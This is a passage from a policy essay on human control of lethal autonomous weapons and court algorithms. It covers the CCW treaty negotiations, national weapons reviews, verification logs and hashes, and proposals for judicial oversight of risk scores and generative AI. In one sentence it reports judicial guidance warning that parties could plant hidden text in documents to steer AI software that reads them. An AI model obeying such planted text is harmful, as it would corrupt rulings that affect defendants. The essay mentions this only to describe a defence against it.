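Huq doubts that the law protects participation for its own sake. He points out that the US Constitution lets defendants choose a lawyer, who then usually speaks for them, and that defendants who represent themselves must follow strict formal rules. The example shows that a defendant need not argue his case personally, but he may still have an interest in whether the person his lawyer addresses understands it.

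Huq also argues that a hearing before a human judge can be humiliating. A powerful stranger goes through a person's failings in public, perhaps in a hurry, and may dislike him. Some people might keep more of their dignity before an impersonal machine. This could well be right for someone applying for welfare, but it is less persuasive for a defendant who denies the charge and wants to be believed.

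People often argue for human involvement with stories like that of Catherine Taylor, which Huq retells from O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was refused federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it. Her case is a good reason to have people check machines that make mistakes, but not to reject a machine that would have avoided this one.

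### Reasons, and a judge under the same law

Parties also want reasons for a decision, and a language model can write them. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use one for disputes over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the result, and the state agency would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would receive reasons signed by a referee who could hardly have worked through them herself in that time.

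Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a machine that perfectly predicts what a good judge would decide does so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, the reasons printed in the ruling are not why the machine reached it. Huq answers that human minds are opaque too, and that a defendant without legal training may find the whole criminal process as baffling as an algorithm.

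Human judges sometimes give reasons that played no part in their decision, but a judge who publishes a reason still commits herself to it. If she does not follow it in the next case, lawyers can ask why, and she has to answer or admit a mistake. A court could make software apply a published reason consistently, which might work better than relying on the judge's memory, but somebody would still have to answer for the reason if it turned out to be bad.

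The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to judgement themselves, under the same law. A judge can be arrested or sued, and she can imagine being the defendant, but a court cannot send software to prison. This objection does not depend on how the machine works inside, so it would apply even to one that never erred and explained itself perfectly.

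The argument's weakness is that many judges run little risk of changing places with the people before them. A well-paid judge is unlikely ever to be jailed for lack of bail money. Juries fit the argument better because jurors are ordinary citizens who may one day be defendants. Huq notes that if the US Constitution forbids judges to take over the jury's role, it would seem to forbid machines to do so too.

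### What people think of machine judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments on how fair people think machine judges are. Participants rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. Much of the apparent preference for human judges may therefore be a preference for hearings and interpretable decisions, which courts with human judges usually provide.

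These results are useful to a court that wants people to accept its rulings, but they cannot show whether machine judges are fair. Software could give every party ten minutes to speak, thank them and ignore everything they said. People might then rate it as fairer even though its decisions had not changed. People can also reject software that works well. According to Huq, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to stop using a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes and go back to human choices, which found far fewer. Huq also suspects that today's discomfort with machines may seem odd to the next generation. If so, a court that relied on surveys to decide what is fair would have to change its view whenever public opinion changed.

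Public opinion has a more formal role in the debate about weapons. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, people not covered by a treaty remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. The ICRC treats opinion polls as one possible marker of that conscience and reports that they suggest general opposition to autonomous weapons, stronger than the opposition to remotely controlled ones. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful or only offers ethical guidance. Even if it can make a weapon unlawful, a poll would have to measure a considered moral view and not just unease about killer robots.

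### Arguments that depend on killing or on a hearing

The claims to be heard and to receive reasons apply mainly in court. An enemy soldier gets no hearing before an attack. Surrender is the nearest equivalent, because a soldier who raises his hands is communicating with the attacker, and the law already requires attackers to respect surrender. A machine that recognised and respected every surrender would meet that duty. Whether the machine understood the soldier would then matter only if the dignity argument is right.

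Mercy matters in both domains, but it matters more in war because a governor can still pardon a prisoner whom a machine sentenced, whereas nobody can spare a soldier after the missile has hit him. The argument that whoever decides should be subject to the same law as the person affected is stronger in courts. In war, the closest equivalent is sharing the enemy's danger, as a soldier does when fighting at close range. The operator of an armed drone may sit thousands of kilometres away, yet most people who accept such drones do not think her safety makes her unfit to decide.

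One of Heyns's arguments applies only to killing. He thinks societies are more reluctant to fight when people must personally decide to kill and live with the consequences. A perfectly accurate weapon would not remove this worry and might make it worse, because a war with few mistakes would be easier to start. His example is the founding of the United Nations by leaders who had made the central decisions of a world war. This is weak evidence, because the scale of the destruction may have moved those leaders more than their own part in the decisions, and fear of nuclear weapons may explain much of the restraint that followed.

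The demand for human attention applies to both weapons and courts, but it is stronger when more is at stake. Few people would insist on it for a parking fine. A tenant who loses 300 euros to an accurate program has a weak claim to a human judge, and an appeal could satisfy it. Someone accused of murder has a much stronger claim, because a conviction also condemns him, and it is doubtful whether a machine that is not answerable to the same law can condemn anyone on behalf of a community. Bail falls in between, since a perfect forecast would settle whether the defendant will return to court, but people would still have to decide how much risk they will accept before they lock somebody up.

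## Proposals for governing autonomous weapons

People who agree that humans should control lethal force still disagree about how to make armies comply. Governments, campaigners and companies have put forward four main proposals:

| Proposal | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Some autonomous weapons entirely, others outside set limits | States that join | Not settled |
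| Existing law with national weapons reviews | Weapons and attacks that are already unlawful | All states at war, though not all have a treaty duty to review weapons | The state that wants the weapon |
| Political declarations | Nothing new | Nobody, legally | Each state that endorses them |
| Company contracts | Uses named in the contract | One company's customer | The company, as far as it can see what the customer does |

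### A treaty with bans and limits

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC wants much the same. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on such rules in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

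The ICRC thought the GGE's July draft was good enough to start negotiations but wanted two additions in any resulting treaty. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those mines. A munition that searches for military trucks would not break this rule, even though its strike would probably kill the driver, because its target profile describes a vehicle.

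The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians or wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a sensor can hardly determine whether these conditions are met. Armed groups and criminals could also acquire or modify such weapons. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning before the conference, according to Anews.

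One objection to the ICRC's proposed ban is that it would cover some attacks that seem no worse than lawful ones. It would forbid even a two-minute autonomous attack on soldiers whom the commander can see in a trench, but would not restrict artillery. Supporters could reply that an exception for short, well-observed attacks would be easy to stretch to cover other attacks.

Russia objects to new restrictions in general. According to a United Nations transcript, it told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for them and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Arkin similarly argues that robots might spare more civilians than soldiers do. But accuracy doesn't resolve the ICRC's worry about criminals, since a murderer would also want a weapon that reliably finds the intended victim.

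The ICRC's other addition would restore the rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, because other targets are more likely to have become civilian objects by the time the weapon strikes. An army might object that its enemy could then protect rocket launchers from autonomous weapons by mounting them on civilian pickups, but the army could still attack the pickups with weapons for which a person chooses the target.

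Neither addition prevents misidentification. In 2003 the Patriot's criteria described a missile, which is a military object by nature. An autonomous weapon with the same criteria would comply with both additions but could still destroy a returning Tornado jet. The ICRC therefore also wanted to keep the draft's requirement to test weapons in realistic and variable conditions.

### Existing law and national reviews

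Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons would rely on international humanitarian law and on each state's own review of its weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

This approach has two advantages. The law already applies to states that would never sign a new treaty, and a national reviewer can examine secret software that no foreign inspector would see. But the reviewer works for the government that wants the weapon, and governments seldom publish the results of their reviews. States also disagree about what the law requires. A munition that searches a town for four hours might pass a review under Israel's interpretation but fail under the ICRC's. Austria warned in September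 that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

The United States told the same meeting that states should explain in more detail how existing rules apply and which measures would help armies follow them. It proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they carry out their obligations. Like France, it also wanted more work on when a modified weapon needs another review. This question matters a great deal for weapons whose software changes often, because updating a target profile can change what a weapon attacks without changing anything a reviewer can see from outside.

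### Declarations without legal force

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states later endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. The declaration covers all military AI, including software that only advises people. Endorsing states say that they should review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their working lives, train people to resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons or set up a body to check whether states follow it.

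The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

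States can endorse nonbinding declarations quickly because they need no parliamentary vote and don't risk a lawsuit. These declarations can influence training and procurement in armies that want to follow them, but they do little to restrain an army that expects to gain from ignoring them. The falling support for REAIM suggests that even voluntary promises have become harder to obtain.

### Limits in company contracts

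AI companies can refuse to let armed forces use their models for certain purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supplied the US defence department but excluded its models' use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He considered current models too unreliable to power autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence.

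The department said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the government or its supplier should set the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence work, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

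Amodei's objection to unreliable models resembles the ICRC's concern about predictability, but a contract binds only one customer, who can turn to another supplier. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department in the same week. The language OpenAI published rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not require a person to approve every strike, so that clause may exclude fewer uses than Anthropic's did.

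Companies can also change their minds, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. They may be unable to see how an army uses a model on a classified network. Many autonomous weapons, including mines and close-in guns, don't need an AI company's products. Contract limits are more useful for software that proposes targets, because armies want the newest models for it.

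### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended before dawn on 21 November. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). About a dozen states supported a one-year deadline, which Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had jointly demanded.

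The Cyprus Mail reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The positions of some other states are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists European and NATO states, China and Iran as supporting a new protocol or being willing to accept one. France may fit both descriptions, because it had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument but had not said that the instrument must be binding.

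The fullest account of the closed talks comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday a draft offered a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that meant. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and later without that presumption.

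At about two in the morning, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

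According to Anews, the final mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument remained open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal by Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which it adopted in 2024. But that mandate named a convention as its goal, and the committee could vote if it failed to reach consensus. The mandate of the experts in Geneva names no treaty as its goal, since the word "protocol" was dropped, and they need consensus at every stage. These two limits probably matter more than the loss of "negotiate".

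The consensus rule also lets states block rules that would not bind them. A CCW protocol applies only to states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and stayed out. It may still have reasons to block a protocol, since a treaty can stigmatize a weapon and make it harder to buy or sell, even for states outside the treaty.

Russian objections to the rules of procedure were a further obstacle, forcing the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Russia had used a similar tactic at the 2024 annual meeting, where it refused to confirm the rules unless the parties restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

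### The General Assembly and the case for leaving

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The resolution followed Assembly resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and the Assembly's 2025 draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The draft's 21 sponsors included six of the seven states that later pushed for negotiations in Geneva.

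Assembly resolutions of this kind create no legal duties, so the vote does not mean that 163 states would sign a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Halfway through the Review Conference, the group's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98. The lower figure may not reflect a fall in support, because only 128 states belong to the CCW, compared with 193 in the General Assembly.

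Supporters of a treaty could try to get round the veto without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General must call a conference if a majority of the parties (65 states) agree. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, though some might hesitate to use a procedure that others would see as hostile. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route. Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they still had a veto at the end.

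The other option is a separate treaty, which states could negotiate through the General Assembly or on their own. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* points out that states chose strong rules over agreement among all the major powers when they banned anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Austria had warned the GGE that a poor definition adopted only to reach consensus could damage the debate for decades. The United States replied that states needed, and could achieve, both quality and consensus.

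The CCW's record supports Austria's position. The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This is slightly too harsh, because its parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003, though that protocol mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in earlier treaty negotiations, told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She dismissed an American proposal to spend five years on the mandate.

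South Korea and India warned in September that parallel forums would fragment the rules, and even South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate, opposed moving the talks elsewhere. The United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons cause much of the concern, would probably stay out of a separate treaty. States can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty because of the danger from Russia.

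A separate treaty might lack Russia and the United States, but a CCW protocol that they didn't join would have the same gap. A separate treaty would at least keep them from weakening the rules beforehand. The case for staying in the CCW would be stronger if two more years of talks could persuade the major powers to accept real limits, but the replacement of "negotiate" with "elaborate" gives little reason to expect that. States could continue the CCW talks in Geneva while preparing a treaty elsewhere, though small delegations would struggle to staff both.

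### Checking software that can change

Violations of any treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to detect. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone's software determines whether it needs a pilot's approval for every strike or chooses its own targets. An army could show inspectors the version that needs approval and install the other the next day. It would also resist showing them the code, because an enemy could use it to find weaknesses.

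The human's role in a strike is hard to reconstruct afterward. The damage looks the same whether an operator studied the target for 20 minutes, approved it in two seconds or never saw it, so a state accused of using a banned autonomous weapon can claim that a person chose the target.

Logs could make such claims easier to test. A weapon could record its software version, target profile, time and area limits, who activated it, and what its sensors detected before the strike. The Vincennes inquiry used such records to establish what the crew had misreported. Timestamps could also show how long reviewers spent on each proposed target, though not whether they were thinking during that time. Israel and its critics dispute how long reviewers spent on the targets Lavender proposed.

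An army can keep its logs secret or delete them. Digital signatures can reveal a changed entry, but not a strike that the army never recorded. A loitering munition destroys any log on board when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the log first, and the enemy may be jamming the link or using the signal to find the munition.

Testing can uncover faults before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but it takes many trials to demonstrate a low error rate. Suppose an army wants to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. The army would need about 3,000 trials without an error. A major software update could require another 3,000. The result would also hold only for conditions like those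 in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

Inspectors could at least check whether the software had changed since the tests. An army could register the software's hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could then compare the registered hash with the hash of the software in a stored weapon, without reading the code. This would catch an undeclared update, provided the inspector could be sure that the weapon runs the file she checked. The army could still switch versions after she leaves.

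Incident reports would let armies learn from one another's mistakes and warn more widely of known faults, such as the Patriot's. The voluntary exchanges the United States proposed could include such faults. Allies have the strongest reason to take part, because their aircraft may be at risk. Rivals would be slower to admit a fault that an enemy could exploit or a victim could use in a claim for compensation. A confidential body could collect reports and remove details that identify a weapon, but states would still decide what to send it.

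None of these measures can reliably prove that a human made the decision. A treaty could still be useful, since the bans on mines and cluster munitions also depend mainly on states' own reports and have no routine inspections. Those weapons leave physical evidence, however, and negotiators could choose rules for autonomous weapons that can also be checked against physical evidence. Inspectors can measure a drone's battery or fuel tank, which limits how long it can search, and its ammunition, which limits how often it can attack. A treaty could also require a state to produce the log of any disputed strike, and treat a missing log as a violation in itself.

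## Proposals for governing algorithms in courts

Courts keep files, transcripts and signed orders, so outsiders can check how a court used an algorithm far more easily than how a drone was used. Lawmakers can therefore regulate the hearing as well as the software. They could require judges to give reasons, make agencies prove that human oversight works, regulate the judge and the software as one system, allow challenges to the algorithm's score, or let software decide minor cases.

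Consider, as a test of these proposals, the hypothetical 21-year-old who scores 5 out of 6 for risk of a new arrest. Suppose prosecutors dropped his pending charge last week, but the county database still lists it. Without the charge, his new-arrest score would be 3. His score for risk of missing court would be 4 either way. The county's matrix recommends cash bail if his new-arrest score is 5 and release on a signed promise to return to court if it is 3. He cannot afford bail.

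### Advice, with reasons from the judge

The cheapest proposal keeps the tool advisory and requires the judge to explain her decision, whether or not she follows the recommendation. If she wrongly says that the defendant has a charge pending, he or his lawyer can correct her immediately. If she says only that the tool rates him high-risk, the error will probably go uncorrected. The rule helps him only if she cites specific facts and does so while he is still in the courtroom.

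Three minutes of explanation in each of 40 cases would take two hours, so judges in a busy court will be tempted to use standard paragraphs. As in *Loomis*, a judge's reasons also can't prove that the decision would have been the same without the score.

Guidance for judges on generative AI also allows software to assist while the judge remains responsible. The judiciary of England and Wales issued its guidance in December 2023 and revised it in 2025. Under it, judges are personally responsible for material that goes out in their name and should not enter anything into a public chatbot that isn't already public. A 2025 revision also warns that a party could plant hidden text in a document to influence software that reads it. A judge who checks only whether the resulting summary reads well would miss the hidden text.

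English judges do not generally have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, whereas Colombia's Constitutional Court requires judges there to tell the parties about any use of AI. The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems is closer to Colombia's position, as it calls for courts to tell people if software has processed their case and to let them object so that a court hears it directly. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines also include recommendations for courts as organisations, which should assess an AI system before adopting it and monitor it afterwards.

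These documents do not bind judges as a statute would, and many judges may have received no guidance at all. In a UNESCO survey of people working in justice systems, published in 2024, 44 per cent had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

### Proof before adoption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies that require human oversight and argues that they rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials remain free to reject the algorithm's advice. The most demanding call for meaningful human involvement, which may include training officials or explaining the output to them.

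Green objects to all three kinds of proposal. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a reviewer who changes almost nothing. Freedom to reject advice helps only if people can tell which advice is wrong, and the evidence suggests that they mostly can't. Green also doubts that training and explanations solve the problem, although they sound more promising. An explanation can make people more willing to trust a wrong answer.

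He also argues that oversight rules make faulty tools look acceptable. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, allowed the use of COMPAS despite its own warnings about the tool, largely because a judge would make the final decision. If judges cannot correct the tool's faults, their presence gives the public a false sense of security. It also lets vendors and agencies avoid accountability by blaming the judge when something goes wrong.

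Green would require a government agency to complete two stages before using an algorithm. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for that kind of decision at all and support any planned human oversight with empirical evidence. Then it must publish this justification and evidence, and it may use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

Producing this evidence would require large trials. Suppose 22 per cent of the people a court releases miss a hearing or are arrested again, and a county hopes the tool will help judges reduce this to 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, the county would need about 6,500 released defendants in each group, or 13,000 in all. The Dane County trial's preliminary data covered fewer than 2,000. A strict burden of proof would therefore keep many tools, including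 some that work, out of small counties. Green could reply that a county unable to test a tool on its own could join a larger trial or do without the tool.

Judges working without algorithms never had to pass such a test. Harris County's magistrates often disagreed on similar cases, so rejecting an algorithm does not make decisions safe. Seeking public approval can also lead to bad decisions, as it did with Flint's water pipes.

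Green's proposal might change nothing at the man's hearing. A good trial of the tool might have revealed that judges seldom notice out-of-date records, and the county would then have had to fix this or give up the tool. But if it simply gave up the tool, the dropped charge would still be in the database, and the judge might still set bail because of it.

### The judge and the software as one system

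Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise lawmakers who respond to a weakness in an algorithm by adding a person. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The lists suggest that a designer can give each task to whichever does it better, but combining people and machines creates new tasks, such as watching a system that is usually right, and new ways to fail. The paper takes no position on whether humans or algorithms should decide.

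Their military example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. Because the new navigation system was prone to errors, the captain used it in manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that two helmsmen did not realise the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

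Adding a human reviewer can still help. A later audit of Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers probably caught many errors. They still missed too many to solve the agency's problem.

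Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify what the human is for. They identify nine possible roles:

- correcting the system's errors and biases, or adapting its output to unusual circumstances;
- taking over or stopping the system when it fails;
- giving reasons for the decision;
- protecting the dignity of the person affected;
- bearing responsibility;
- showing that somebody has done something about the risk;
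- slowing the process down;
- keeping a human in a job;
- helping people use the system.

Each role has different requirements. A judge who corrects errors must be able to change the result. A judge who only explains the result must understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A judge who is there to take the blame needs neither that understanding nor that power. The roles can also conflict, because a judge who spends time listening to every defendant may have less time to check records.

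If lawmakers don't want to assign a role to the human in the loop, Crootof and colleagues suggest requiring designers and users to state what that role is. Those who describe it accurately could receive lighter scrutiny, and those who refuse or mislead could face fines. An agency that gives judges 40 seconds for each case could then no longer defend a tool by saying that judges catch its errors.

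The three offer American railway regulation as a model. Designers of certain train-control systems must plan for an operator's imperfect memory and limited ability to process information, warn the operator in time to act, and explain what the automation has done. They must place displays near the controls that affect them and use no more than seven colours. Companies must also keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare those assumptions with experience. The rules for nuclear reactors and medical devices rely more on guidance than on such detailed requirements.

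Regulators developed these rules for machines whose failures can kill people, so copying them for courts would be expensive, and bail hearings vary more than work in a train cab. But a court could record its assumptions at little expense. If the county assumes that judges will spot outdated charges, it can write this down and check it against the number they spot.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports looking at the whole arrangement. It describes ways human oversight can fail, many of them outside the human's control, and argues that the law should assign responsibility accordingly instead of scapegoating the human. It distinguishes three kinds of human involvement: monitoring that cannot really affect the result, a single action at the end, and continuing interaction with the machine. A judge who receives a finished score can only take a single action at the end. The 21-year-old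 would go home if the judge could interact with the software during the hearing, correcting the pending charge and having the score recalculated.

### Four changes to how judges see a score

Under one proposal, the judge reads the file, hears both sides and records a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's score. She can then change her decision, and the court keeps a record of both the provisional and final decisions. This guards against automation bias, and comparing them across cases shows how often the score influences her.

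Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested something similar with volunteers who used an AI's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. In some versions, the volunteers had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These versions reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people liked them least. Judges have more experience and more at stake, so the result may not apply to them. Deciding first could also lead a judge to defend a poor initial judgement against an accurate score.

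Another design shows the uncertainty in a risk score. Instead of "5 out of 6", the screen could say that 140 of 400 earlier defendants with this score (35 per cent) were arrested again after release, and that the true rate for similar people is probably between 30 and 40 per cent. Even an exact rate would not show whether this particular defendant would be arrested again. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence helped volunteers judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make their joint decisions with the AI more accurate.

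A court could also test whether judges are paying attention by inserting errors into case files, as airports do by adding images of weapons to luggage X-rays. Staff would take a closed case, change a fact, such as adding someone else's conviction, and put it among the day's files. If the judge missed the error, the system would alert her before she could issue an order. Nobody should plant an error in a pending case, because the defendant could go to jail if the system failed.

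Research on visual search partly supports this idea. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. More frequent errors might likewise keep judges alert, though checking a criminal record is a different task from scanning a picture, and judges may resent being tested.

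Finally, the court can log every override with its reason and have a reviewer compare similar cases, look for repeated reasons, such as an out-of-state address, and report back to the judge and the agency. But a single judge's log is small, so it would be unfair to rank judges on one year's results. Suppose that, in the long run, 20 per cent of the people a judge releases against the tool's advice are arrested again. In a year with 60 such releases, chance alone could easily produce anything from 6 to 18 arrests. The log also contains no outcomes for the people she jailed.

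Crootof and colleagues suggest that a medical system should respond differently to a doctor who reports one error, a head of practice who reports a pattern, and a hospital that is deciding whether to keep using the tool. Courts could do the same. If a defendant's record still listed a dropped charge, the judge would correct the record, the chief judge would find out how many other dropped charges were still listed, and the county would decide whether to suspend the tool until staff had corrected the database.

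### Opening the score to challenge

Idaho has gone further than most American states in opening pretrial risk assessment tools to inspection. A 2019 law requires the data and documents used to build and validate these tools to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. Defendants may see the calculations and data behind their own scores, and developers cannot withhold this information by claiming it is a trade secret.

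A right like this could help the 21-year-old more directly than the other proposals. His lawyer would receive the nine answers before the hearing, notice the pending charge and bring proof that prosecutors had dropped it. The score would fall to 3, and the matrix would recommend release. He would need a lawyer with time to read the answers, but many American courts hold first bail hearings without a lawyer. The county would have to pay for the lawyer as well as the disclosure.

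A county that insists on a published points table may lose little predictive accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older statistical methods, perhaps because a criminal record contains too few facts for complex models to find much more. Manchanda and colleagues would avoid secret or overly complicated formulas in criminal justice altogether.

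A defendant can check his own record, but it takes an audit of many cases to find out whether the formula treats groups differently. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both could be right, as this invented example shows:

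| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 250 |
| Arrested again and rated high-risk | 300 | 150 |
| Not arrested again but rated high-risk | 200 | 100 |
| Share of high-risk people arrested again | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not arrested again who were rated high-risk | 40% | 13% |

The last row follows from the others. If p is the share of a group arrested again, v the share of high-risk people arrested again, and c the share of those arrested again whom the tool had rated high-risk, then:

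share wrongly rated high-risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

In the example, v and c are 60 per cent in both groups, but p is 50 per cent in one and 25 per cent in the other. An imperfect tool cannot make all three measures equal across groups when p differs. If a law requires an audit for bias without naming a measure, the auditor has to choose one, and a company can choose the one on which it does well. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to choose the measure themselves.

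An audit should cover the judges as well as the score. Manchanda and colleagues found two magistrates in Harris County whose usual decision patterns led to different results in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. For people in this age group, an audit of the score alone could miss the bigger source of unequal treatment.

### Letting software decide first

The last proposal would let software decide cases that are small or where the parties consent, and let the losing side appeal to a human judge. People often cite Estonia as the pioneer. In 2019 *Wired* reported that its Ministry of Justice wanted a "robot judge" for disputes of less than 7,000 euros. In 2022 the ministry denied having any such project. It was instead looking at automating procedural steps, including in its fast payment-order procedure for simple debt claims. A debtor can stop that procedure by objecting,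 so automating it would be closer to processing uncontested bills than to judging disputes.

Chinese courts use software much more widely, but the Supreme People's Court declared in December 2022 that AI may not replace a judge's decision, that its results serve only as a reference, and that users may stop using it at any time. In 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen introduced a language model that helps judges with tasks including drafting.

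The rule may protect judges' independence less than it appears to, because it lets courts use AI results to supervise judges as well as to advise them. In July 2022 the *South China Morning Post* reported that judges had to consult the system in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. If courts enforced these requirements, judges had a strong reason to agree with the software.

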